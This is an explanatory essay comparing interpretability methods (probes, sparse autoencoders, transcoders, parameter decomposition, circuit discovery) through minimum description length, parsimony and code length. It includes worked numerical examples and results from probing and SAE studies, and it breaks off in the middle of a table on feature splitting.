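# How circuit discovery, probing and sparse decomposition relate: compression, parsimony and common measures

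## What the methods do and what it means to compress

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Training sets millions or billions of numbers inside the network, and because nobody chooses them individually, the finished network comes with no explanation of how it works. Researchers use several kinds of method to find one, and with nearly all of them they look for something compact, such as a simple classifier, a handful of active parts, or a small piece of the network. It is much less clear whether these are all compact in the same sense, or whether one scale could measure them all.

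### The network

Most of the work concerns the transformer, the design behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from one token's position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then works on every position separately. Both add their results to the running vector instead of replacing it. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as

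h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the running vector after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the same vector once attention has added its share. Because everything is a sum, one can split the final vector into contributions from individual heads and MLPs.

The weights are the numbers in the network's attention and MLP matrices. Training fixes them, so they are the same for every input. The activations are the vectors the network computes from an input, so they change with the input. A method that explains activations therefore needs a set of inputs to run the network on, and its results depend to some extent on which inputs are used.

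Taking such a network apart neuron by neuron works badly, because a single neuron (one coordinate of an activation) often responds to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars. The usual explanation is superposition. A space of n dimensions has only n perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore give each concept its own direction with only a little interference, provided that few concepts are present at once. On this view, Bereska and Gavves write, the network we observe is a compressed simulation of a larger, sparser network with one concept per neuron. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues point out that neurons with mixed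 meanings can arise without it, but it explains why researchers who want a short description of a network so often begin by making the description longer.

### The methods

A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to predict a label from activations. The researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activation h at a chosen point, labels each input (positive or negative sentiment, say) and fits the classifier. A linear probe computes Wh + b and turns the result into a prediction. High accuracy on fresh inputs shows that the label can be predicted from the activations, but not that the later layers use that information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that a probe can only find a concept that somebody has already thought of and defined well enough to label.

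A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, needs no labels. It is itself a small network with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the activation h into a much longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero, and the decoder rebuilds h as a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary D, so that h ≈ Dz. The classic training objective is

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second penalises the total size of the entries of z, and λ sets how much error to accept for a sparser z. The aim is to keep L0, the number of nonzero entries, small, but a count has no useful gradient for training, so the loss penalises total size instead. Each dictionary entry is called a *feature*, and a person or another language model names it based on the inputs that activate it. A *transcoder* has the same architecture as an SAE but is trained to reproduce an MLP's output from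 its input. Its features describe a step of the computation, while an SAE's features describe the activations at a single point in the model.

*Parameter decomposition* splits up a model's weights. Sharkey and colleagues object that SAEs and their relatives decompose the activations that enter and leave a mechanism, but not the mechanism itself. Parameter decomposition writes the weights as a sum, W = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C, and looks for a split in which most of the parts could be removed on any one input with hardly any change to the output. Different inputs may need different parts.

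*Circuit discovery* treats the network as a graph. The nodes are usually attention heads and MLPs, though they can also be features, and the edges are the routes by which one node's output reaches another. The researcher picks a task, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and collects a set of such sentences. The researcher then patches an edge, replacing the value it carries with the value from an altered sentence, and measures how much the score for the right answer changes. ACDC, an algorithm that automates the search, works backwards from the output and deletes every edge whose patching changes the score by less than a threshold τ. The remaining subgraph is the circuit. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit, which generally reproduces the behaviour less closely.

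| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Does a human supply the concept? | What is kept small | What counts as error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations, with a label for each | A classifier | Yes, through the labels | The classifier (often just a linear map) | Wrong or unsure label predictions |
| SAE | Activations from one point in the network | A dictionary of features, and the few in use on each input | No; names come afterwards | Features in use (L0) | Distance between activation and reconstruction |
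| Transcoder | Inputs and outputs of an MLP | As for an SAE | No; names come afterwards | Features in use (L0) | Distance between true and predicted output |
| Parameter decomposition | The weights, and inputs to run them on | Parts that sum to the weights | No | Parts needed on each input | Change in the network's output without the other parts |
| Circuit discovery | The network, a task dataset and altered inputs | A subgraph | Partly: the task, but not the steps | Nodes or edges | Gap between circuit and full network on the task |

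### Starting from the parts or from the concept

Sharkey and colleagues sort this work into two approaches by where it starts. Reverse engineering starts with the network, splits it into components, proposes what each one does and tests the proposal. Concept-based interpretability starts with concepts that a person thinks the network might use and looks for components that match them.

Probing is a concept-based method. SAEs, transcoders and parameter decomposition carry out the first step of reverse engineering. Circuit discovery combines the two approaches, because the researcher first defines a task in human terms and then works out which parts of the network contribute to it and how.

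The case for reverse engineering is that a network may not use any concept a person would think to look for. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition (adding as on a clock face). It used a Fourier transform rather than adding and carrying as a person would. Researchers recognised this only in retrospect, so it is unlikely that anyone would have prepared labels for it in advance. The drawback is that a decomposition may not contain the concept one needs, whereas a probe can test for a chosen concept directly.

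Reviewers disagree on how much of this counts as mechanistic. Sharkey and colleagues include both approaches. Bereska and Gavves contrast top-down, concept-based work with bottom-up, mechanistic work. Barez and colleagues include probing only when the researcher also intervenes, for example by erasing the direction that the probe found and checking whether the network's behaviour changes. A more basic problem for comparing lengths is that a probe has to account for only one label and can ignore everything else in the activation, while an SAE has to account for the whole activation. A ten-number probe and a ten-feature reconstruction are both short, but they describe different things. Their errors are also in different units, since the probe's is a rate of wrong labels and the SAE's is a squared distance.

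### Counting in bits

Bits are the most developed attempt at a shared unit. Suppose that a sender and a receiver have agreed on a code, and the sender wants to transmit some data. The description length is the number of bits that this takes. The minimum description length principle, or MDL, holds roughly that the best explanation of the data is the one that yields the shortest description. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, trace it to a 1978 paper by Jorma Rissanen, which used a two-part code. The sender first transmits a model and then the data with the model's help:

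total length = length of model + length of data given model

A string of 1,000 binary digits that repeats 01, except for five flipped digits, takes 1,000 bits to send digit by digit. It takes 72 bits if the sender and receiver have agreed on a code for repeating patterns. In this code, the message contains, in order, the length of the repeating block (10 bits, enough for any length up to 1,000), the block itself (2 bits for "01"), the number of corrections (10 bits) and the position of each correction (10 bits each, or 50 in total).

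The same code also allows a block of 1,000 digits, which is the whole string. That model needs no corrections, but it takes 1,020 bits to describe because the description must include everything the model memorises. A two-part code therefore penalises explanations that fit perfectly only because they repeat the data.

Most models give probabilities rather than patterns with exceptions, and there the conversion is that an outcome with probability p costs −log₂ p bits. An even chance costs one bit, a near certainty almost nothing. If both sides know the pattern, and know that each digit departs from it with probability 0.005, then each of the 995 regular digits costs about 0.007 bits and each of the five exceptions about 7.6. That makes some 45 bits in all, plus perhaps 10 to transmit the figure 0.005. Anything that outputs probabilities gets a length in this way, probes included. In the general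 formula of Grünwald and Roos, one picks the model γ that minimises

−log π(γ) − log p̄_γ(zⁿ)

where π is a distribution over the candidate models and p̄_γ(zⁿ) is the probability that model γ gives to the n observed items. The first term pays for the model and the second for the data.

One alternative to the two-part code is a prequential code, which avoids transmitting the fitted parameters. The sender and receiver start from the same estimator, refit it after every item and use the current fit to code the next. For a simple rate, Grünwald and Roos suggest the estimate (m₁ + ½)/(m + 1), where m₁ is the number of hits among the first m items. Coding the exceptions in the string this way takes about 51 bits, compared with 55 for sending the rate and then the digits. Learning the rate still adds bits, because the early predictions are poor.

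In all of this the receiver recovers every digit. Interpretability methods mostly settle for less. An SAE's reconstruction is somewhat off, and a circuit misses some of the behaviour. This is lossy compression, in which a description has two figures attached to it, a length and an error, and a lower length is an improvement only if the error stays put. In the example:

| Message | Bits | Wrong digits out of 1,000 |
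|---|---|---|
| Block "0", no corrections | 11 | about 500 |
| Block "01", no corrections | 12 | 5 |
| Block "01", two corrections | 42 | 3 |
| Block "01", all corrections | 72 | 0 |

The second bit of the block is obviously worth sending, but the last 60 bits are harder to judge. Someone who counts a wrong digit as equal to 5 bits should stop at the 12-bit message, and someone who counts it as 100 should send everything. Lossless coding avoids the question because an error counts as the number of bits needed to correct it. In lossy coding, a person has to choose how many bits an error is worth. The λ in the SAE objective sets the same kind of trade-off, but it weights sparsity instead of error. Instead of choosing a weight, one can report the whole curve of length against error.

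### Three senses of simplicity

Bits are also only one way to measure how simple a description is. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes three measures. *Parsimony* is the number of entities an explanation posits. *Conciseness* is its description length in bits, given a shared background theory. *Kolmogorov complexity* is the length of the shortest program that generates it. Lower is simpler on each measure, but the three may rank explanations differently.

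The more parsimonious of these two descriptions of the string is far less concise. Describing it as a single block of 1,000 digits uses one entity and takes 1,020 bits, while describing it as the block "01" with five corrections uses six entities but takes only 72 bits.

Kolmogorov complexity can disagree with conciseness as well. In a code that spells digits out, the first million binary digits of π take twice as many bits as half a million coin tosses. But a short program can print the digits of π, while almost certainly no program much shorter than the tosses can print them, so π's digits have the lower Kolmogorov complexity. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so it is more of an ideal than a score one could report. Conciseness is computable, but only relative to the agreed code. If the two sides had agreed on "01" beforehand, they would not have needed the 12 bits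 for the block.

The quantities that interpretability researchers usually report, L0 for an SAE and the number of edges for a circuit, are counts, so they measure parsimony. Counts are easy to take and understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn, however, that it is not always clear what should count as an entity, and that a count treats very complex and very simple objects alike. For example, in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model often used in circuit research, one attention head has 196,608 weights (four matrices of 768 by 64), while one SAE feature on the model's running vector has 1,536, half in the encoder and half in the decoder. Either can serve as one node in a circuit, so node counts for a circuit of heads and a circuit of features are not in the same unit.

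## Probing as a short description of labels

Probes are the easiest of these methods to score in bits, because a probe already outputs probabilities. A common test case is part-of-speech tagging. The labels are the tags (noun, verb and so on) that people have given to every word in a set of sentences, and hᵢ is the language model's activation for word i. The model's own weights stay fixed. With K possible tags, a linear probe computes

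p(y | hᵢ) = softmax(Ahᵢ + b)

Here A has one row for each tag, and the softmax function turns the K scores into probabilities. Training adjusts A and b to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p(yᵢ | hᵢ) over the tagged words. Researchers then usually report accuracy, the fraction of words in sentences held back from training for which the most probable tag is correct.

A probe can tag parts of speech accurately even if each activation encodes only the identity of the word it came from. With enough capacity, the probe can memorise from its training labels that "dog" is a noun and "the" is a determiner. Most words in the held-back sentences also occur in the training sentences, so the probe will tag those correctly too. The grammatical information then comes from the human labels, and the network supplies only the identity of the word.

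### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of this memorising a probe can do. They drew a random tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary, and gave every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence. Grammar is no help with such a control task. A probe can succeed only by identifying the word and recalling its tag. They then defined

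selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent layers, using 45 tags. On its first contextual layer, a linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly, and a probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units tagged 97.3%. On the control task the linear probe scored 71.2% and the larger one 92.8%, so their selectivities were 26.0 and 4.5. The larger probe was only a tenth of a point more accurate on the real task but had a far greater capacity to memorise. With its hidden layer cut to 10 units, it still tagged 97.2% of words correctly, and its control accuracy fell to 80.6%. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way of restraining probes, did not reliably help.

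Selectivity can also change how one interprets a comparison of layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), and hardly more accurate than on an untrained version of the network (96.3%). But its selectivity was highest on the second layer, at 31.4, against 26.0 on the first and 20.6 on the untrained version. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that probes on that layer may be relying on it.

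Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a baseline for probe accuracy in their 2026 survey. However, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) point out in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that the best possible solver of a control task is a lookup table, so maximising selectivity means choosing a probe that is bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, since memorising words is part of knowing a language. Selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model, and its accuracy on control tags was 74.48%, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, though the paper's other experiments indicated the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to control tasks' assumption that a representation cannot hold anything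 useful for predicting random labels.

### Sending the labels in bits

A researcher who uses selectivity still has to search for a good probe size and decide how much accuracy to give up for higher selectivity. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combine accuracy and effort into a single number. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations h₁, …, hₙ, but only the sender has the labels. They measure how many bits the sender needs to transmit the labels.

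Without any learning, the sender can use a uniform code, which treats all K labels as equally likely:

L_uniform = n log₂ K

In their first experiment, the probe's training set has 950,028 tagged words and 45 possible tags, which comes to about 5.2 million bits. If the receiver already had a trained probe p, the labels would take only

L_p = −Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

bits, which is the probe's cross-entropy, summed instead of averaged. The receiver does not have the probe, though, so the message has to pay for it somehow. Voita and Titov use two ways of doing this.

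The *variational code* pays for the weights explicitly. Both sides agree in advance on a prior distribution α over the probe's weights θ. The sender then fits a second distribution, β, which gives each weight a range of values instead of one exact value. The total is

L_variational = KL(β ‖ α) − E_{θ∼β} [ Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | hᵢ) ]

The second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the labels with weights drawn from β. The first, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far β departs from the prior and gives the number of bits needed to describe the weights. Under a standard normal prior, for instance, a weight to which β assigns mean zero and standard deviation 0.1 takes about 2.6 bits. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.001 raises this to about 9.2 bits, while leaving the weight's distribution the same as the prior takes none. Training minimises the sum of the two terms,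 so it makes a weight more precise only if this saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the description of the weights. The prior that Voita and Titov chose also favours sparse probes, and training removes units that save fewer bits on the labels than they take to describe.

The *online code* is the prequential code of the previous section, applied in blocks. The sender transmits the first block of n₁ labels with the uniform code. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, from the same random seed, and the sender uses it to code the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far, and carry on until the labels run out. If there are S blocks and θᵢ is the probe trained on the first i of them, then

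L_online = n₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ₌₁^{S−1} Σ_{j in block i+1} log₂ p_{θᵢ}(yⱼ | hⱼ)

A probe that needs many examples pays through its poor predictions on the early blocks.

As an invented example, take 1,000 yes-or-no labels in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 600, and two representations of the same inputs:

| Labels sent | Labels the probe has trained on | Bits with representation A | Bits with representation B |
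|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 60 | 95 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 80 | 140 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 | 180 | 180 |
| Total | | 420 | 515 |

In the last block, both probes need 0.3 bits per label, so the final loss alone does not distinguish the representations. The code for B is still 95 bits longer because its probe needed more labels to reach that loss. Voita and Titov suggest estimating the model's share of the total code length by subtracting the code length of the labels under a probe trained on all the data. If that probe also needs 0.3 bits per label, or 300 bits in all, the model's share is 120 bits for A and 215 bits for B.

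Those 120 bits depend on the training procedure as well as the representation. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that a prequential length does not penalise the model's complexity as such and depends on the learning algorithm. A different optimiser or division into blocks would change both totals, so they are comparable only when everything except the representation is the same.

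### Where accuracy fails and code length succeeds

To test the method, Voita and Titov reused the ELMo data and control tags of Hewitt and Liang. They deliberately chose a probe with low selectivity, which had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Layer 0 is ELMo's embedding layer, which represents each word without its context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control tags | Variational code in kilobits, real / control | Online code in kilobits, real / control |
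|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0 the probe predicted the random control tags more accurately than the real ones. A control tag depends only on the word, whereas the real tag of a word like "love" depends on the sentence, which layer 0 has no access to. Unlike accuracy, the variational code correctly ranks the real tags ahead, since the control tags take 64% more bits. Training with this code also produced a smaller probe for the real tags. Its two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 33 and 49, compared with 214 and 137 for the control tags.

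The result did not depend on one choice of probe. At layer 0, accuracy was higher for the control tags in eight of ten configurations, but the variational code was always shorter for the real tags, at 159 to 163 kilobits compared with 254 to 336 for the control tags. Changing the random seed reversed the accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2 but not their ranking by code length. Stability is weaker evidence here than in the control comparison, because nobody knows independently which of the two layers represents parts of speech better.

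Voita and Titov also compared the trained ELMo with a copy in which random matrices replaced all the weights above layer 0. On part-of-speech tags from layer 1, accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, while the online code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. Six other labelling tasks gave broadly similar results, with some inconsistencies. For coreference (deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing), the variational code on layer 2 was slightly shorter for the random network than for the trained one, at 54.3 kilobits against 56.8, but the online code was longer for the random network, at 65 kilobits against 55. On two more tasks, the two codes ranked layers 1 and 2 differently. Their results agree well enough to support the large contrasts, but I would not read much into a difference of a few per cent.

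### Information and ease of extraction

The deeper challenge to probing concerns what it is supposed to measure. If the question is how much information a representation R holds about a label T, information theory has a standard answer, the mutual information

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label and H(T | R) is what remains of it once R is known. A probe's expected cross-entropy can never be below H(T | R), so a better probe always gives a closer estimate. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that one should use the best probe available, however large. On their view there is no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation encoding it.

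They then show that this makes the quantity useless for studying networks. By a theorem called the data-processing inequality, no computation on a sentence S can add information about T. BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, computes its activations from the sentence alone, so they cannot hold more about T than the sentence does. Nor can they hold less, provided that no two sentences produce the same activations, because one could then in principle work back from the activations to the sentence:

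I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

The first and last quantities are the same, so all three are equal. The argument doesn't depend on training, so it would also apply to a random network that kept sentences distinct. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of language, not of BERT.

In practice, probes are not perfect. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever its context, in eleven languages. For part-of-speech tags, BERT did better in only five languages, by less than 9% each time. In the other six, its estimate was lower than fastText's. In theory this cannot happen with perfect probes, and they attribute it to the difficulty of learning from finite data. They acknowledge that researchers who prefer simple probes may instead want to measure how easily the information can be extracted, and they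 urge future work to define this ease of extraction.

A definition was already available in Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They fix a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes, and measure uncertainty by the lowest expected loss that any member of the family can reach:

H_V(Y | X) = inf_{f∈V} E[−log₂ f[X](Y)]

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

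The symbol ∅ means that the predictor gets no input. Usable information equals mutual information when V contains every possible function, but computation can increase usable information when V is restricted. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which in principle determines the original text but is of no practical use to a reader until someone decrypts it.

A smaller example shows the same thing for probes. Let an activation have two coordinates, each +1 or −1 at random, and let the label record whether they are equal. The two coordinates determine the label, so the mutual information is one bit. No linear probe can do better than guessing, so the usable information for linear probes is zero. If the next layer multiplies the coordinates, which a linear probe cannot do, then a linear probe can read the label off the product. The usable information rises to one bit,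 although the layer has added no new information about the label.

This answers the objection, though it makes every result depend on V, the family of allowed probes. Code length is closely related to usable information, but it also counts the bits needed to choose a probe from V. As the number of labels grows, those bits become negligible per label, and if training finds the best probe in V, the average code length per label approaches H_V(Y | X).

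### What the receiver gets for free

MDL probing compresses the list of labels. The code length excludes the activations, because the receiver has them from the start, and it also excludes the computation that produced them. Each ELMo activation has 1,024 numbers. At 32 bits per number, the activations for the probe's 950,028 training words would take about 31 billion bits, some 6,000 times as many as the labels take under the uniform code. A short code for the labels is therefore a short description of how to get from activations to labels, not of how the network computed the activations.

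Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, used an online code to score explanations that highlight the important words in a prompt. The labels to be sent were facts about the model's own behaviour, such as whether it had answered from the supplied text or from memory, and the receiver already had the scores of the top five words. Scores obtained by deleting words one at a time gave shorter codes than gradient-based scores. The code length measures how well an explanation predicts the model's behaviour, but a good predictor need not be part of the mechanism that produces that behaviour.

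### Decodable and used

The same gap affects ordinary probes. A network may carry information that its later layers never use, perhaps because it correlates with something they do use. A probe can still pick up this information, because it is trained to lower its loss on the labels using any pattern in the activations, without access to what the later layers do. In one experiment on OLMo language models, *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) found that a probe could identify where the researchers had disturbed the activations even when the model's own answer about the location was wrong.

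Testing whether a model uses the information a probe decodes requires an intervention. In amnesic probing, the researcher removes the decodable information about a label from the activations and checks whether this hurts the model's performance more than a random removal of similar size. The result can depend on the removal method. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that with an older method, random removal hurt performance more than removing certain grammatical information, so the test could not establish that the model used that information. With two more precise methods, removing the grammatical information hurt performance more than random removal.

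One can also push activations along the probe's direction and see whether the output changes accordingly. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) did this with ordinary least-squares probes, which have no penalty on their weights, and with ridge probes, which penalize the squared size of their weights. On both a small hidden-Markov-model testbed and Llama-2-7B, the least-squares probes fitted the labels best, but steering with them had virtually no effect, while the ridge probes steered mostly faithfully. Overfitting explains part of this on Llama, where the least-squares probe's loss rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on held-out data. It cannot explain all of it, because on the small testbed the least-squares probe had about a tenth of the ridge probe's loss on held-out data, and steering with it still had virtually no effect.

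This result gives some support to the idea that short descriptions find real mechanisms. A ridge penalty is, apart from constants, the code length of the weights under a normal prior, so the probe penalised for the code length of its weights was also the one that found a direction the network uses. But the experimenters chose the strength of the penalty by how well the probe steered, and minimising code length might have selected a different strength.

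A probe's direction can also mix information the model uses with information it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) decomposed a true/false probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into SAE features, and ranked the features both by their alignment with the probe and by how sensitive the model's behaviour was to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating features that ranked high on both flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for the same number of features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe and 1% for random ones.

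MDL probing also has this limitation. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) used an online code to measure how easily a probe could extract a person's gender from the activations of BERT and similar models reading short biographies. Some techniques for reducing gender bias made the models' outputs less biased but made gender easier to extract.

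Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, combined a code with an intervention. They fed sine waves of 2 to 250 Hz to Chronos-Bolt, Amazon's time-series forecasting model, and trained probes to tell higher from lower frequencies at seven thresholds. In the model's four decoder blocks, the online code saved nearly 100% of the bits that the uniform code needs, but it saved none when the labels were random. Yet the model itself could continue the waves accurately only up to about 25 Hz, and above 130 Hz its output collapsed.

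They then erased the linearly decodable difference between low and high frequencies. Erasing it from the most damaging combination of layers raised the error in the generated frequency from 137.71 to 140.75, while erasing it from the output layer alone lowered the error to 134.25. They estimated that a model with no frequency information would have an error of about 145. The intact model's error was already close to that, so the experiment could show little about how much the model relied on the information.

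## Sparse autoencoders as a short description of activations

A sparse autoencoder is a compression method in a more literal sense than an MDL probe, because it compresses the network's activations rather than labels. However, a good compression need not use the same parts as the network.

### From activation to features and back

The encoder multiplies the activation h by a matrix, adds a bias, and applies a rule σ that sets most of the results to zero. The decoder turns the remaining numbers back into a vector:

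z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The vector h has d numbers, and z has D numbers, one for each dictionary entry. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one entry.

Superposition is why D is made larger than d. Suppose a network represents three concepts in an activation of two numbers, using directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first concept is present, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). An encoder that takes the dot product of h with each direction gets 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, which leaves (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns exactly (2, 0). If the first two concepts are both present with strength 2, the activation is (1, 1.73), the encoder gets 1, 1 and −2, and the reconstruction is (0.5, 0.87), which is half as long as it should be. Three concepts therefore fit into two dimensions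 as long as they rarely occur together. A dictionary with two entries could also rebuild every activation, but it could not give each concept its own entry.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the network as solving a compression problem too, with superposition as the most efficient encoding when a task requires more features than a layer has dimensions.

The L1 penalty λ‖z‖₁ makes z sparse, but it also makes the SAE underestimate every strength. If one entry is active and its true strength is a, minimising (a − z)² + λz gives z = a − λ/2. The SAE could also reduce the penalty without making z any sparser, by shrinking z and lengthening the decoder's directions to compensate, so researchers fix the length of each direction at one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes several newer designs. A TopK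 SAE keeps the k largest entries for each activation and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. BatchTopK keeps k entries per activation on average, which lets some activations use more than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for every entry.

### How many bits an SAE takes

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a two-part code, in which the decoder is the model and each activation has its own code z. Because most of z is zero, the sender needs to transmit only the nonzero entries. Each takes log₂ D bits to identify and B bits to give its strength, so the length per activation is at most about

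L0 (B + log₂ D)

This is an upper bound because it ignores how often each entry occurs and because the order in which the sender lists the entries carries no information.

One example is a public SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with L0 = 65 and D = 25,000. With B = 7, each token takes 65 × (7 + 14.61) = 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 coordinates of the raw activation at the same precision takes 5,376 bits.

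Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider the opposite extreme, a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible activation, so that L0 is 1. An activation depends on the text so far, so for texts of 128 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,257 there are 50,257¹²⁸ entries, and identifying one takes 1,999 bits. They give the description length as 13,993 bits, which seems to come from multiplying B by log₂ D. Their formula adds the two, which gives 2,006 bits.

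| Description of one activation | L0 | Dictionary entries | Bits | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw vector | 768 | 768 | 5,376 | Rounding only |
| SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 | 7% of the variance |
| One entry per activation | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 | Rounding only |

The SAE still has the shortest code, but it is 30% shorter than the memorising dictionary's rather than ten times shorter. The memorising dictionary's code is also shorter than the raw vector, so code length alone is a weak argument against memorisation. Decoder size is a much stronger argument, since the memorising dictionary would need more than 10⁶⁰⁰ vectors.

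For the ordinary SAE, the decoder adds little to the description length. It has 25,000 × 768 = 19.2 million numbers, or 614 million bits at 32 bits each. The SAE describes each token in 3,971 fewer bits than the raw vector, so the savings match the decoder's size after about 155,000 tokens, or 39,000 if 8 bits per number are enough. Leask and colleagues trained their GPT-2 SAEs on 300 million tokens, and spread over that many, the decoder would add about 2 bits per token.

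The SAE's error matters more, and it makes the comparison much less fair than Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest when they call it slightly unfair. By Shannon's formula for normally distributed numbers, an ideal code that may miss 7% of the variance needs ½ log₂(1/0.07), or about 1.9 bits, per coordinate. That is about 1,470 bits for the whole vector, and fewer if the activations vary more in some directions than in others. The SAE's code could also be shortened to about 1,100 bits by not encoding the order of the entries. On these figures, most of the saving over 5,376 bits comes from tolerating the error rather than from sparsity.

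All of these lengths also apply only to a receiver who doesn't have the network. A receiver with GPT-2 could recompute every activation from the text, which takes 15.6 bits per token to send, but would learn nothing about what the activations represent.

The strengths account for 455 of the SAE's 1,405 bits. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, removed them by setting every active entry to 1, which reduces B to zero. They were concerned that SAEs hide uninterpretable information in the exact strengths. The binary features were easier to interpret on average but reconstructed the activations less accurately. More of them were also active extremely often, in one case on over half of all tokens, and these were hard to interpret. When features were weighted by how often they fire, the ordinary SAE scored slightly better on interpretability, so the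 information in the strengths seems to have moved elsewhere.

### Choosing a dictionary by its length

To apply MDL, Ayonrinde and colleagues fix a tolerated error and train SAEs of different widths and sparsities that meet it. They then round the strengths as coarsely as the tolerance allows and pick the SAE with the shortest code. They tried this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images, with about 5 bits per strength and the same test error throughout. In wide dictionaries with a low L0, the features looked like whole digits from the dataset, and identifying the active entries took many bits. Narrow dictionaries with a high L0 used many bits for the strengths, and their features looked like small fragments or dots. The shortest code came from a dictionary between these extremes, whose features resembled pen strokes that several digits could share.

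Minimising L0 alone would have led to the memorised digits, so the experiment supports counting bits instead. But it was a small test on images rather than a network's activations, and the judgement that strokes are the right parts came from visual inspection.

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of the language model GPT-2 small. Their figures show how L0 can fail to reflect the description length that a wide dictionary adds. The table below lists five of the SAEs, and its last column gives the formula's result with B = 7.

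| Dictionary entries | L0 | Squared error | Bits per activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 584 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 788 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 904 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 958 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 1,035 |

Increasing the dictionary from 12,288 to 98,304 entries leaves L0 unchanged and reduces the error by 22%. It also makes the code 15% longer, because identifying each active entry takes three more bits. Whether that is a good tradeoff again depends on how many bits the error is worth.

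### Splitting and merging features

As dictionaries grow, broad features often split into narrower ones. The blog-post version of *Interpretability as Compression* gives examples of useful and wasteful feature splitting. Replacing a feature for mathematical terminology with separate features for quantifiers and category theory adds a useful distinction, but having dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts mostly wastes space.

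A toy model shows when splitting saves bits. Let A and B be two concepts that are either present or absent, each with probability 0.1. An SAE can have one feature for A and one for B, and add them when both are present. Or it can have three features: A alone, B alone, and both together. The reconstructions are identical. If the code treats each feature separately, a feature that is on with probability p takes

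H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per activation.

| | A and B independent: both present 1% of the time | A and B correlated: both present 9% of the time |
|---|---|---|
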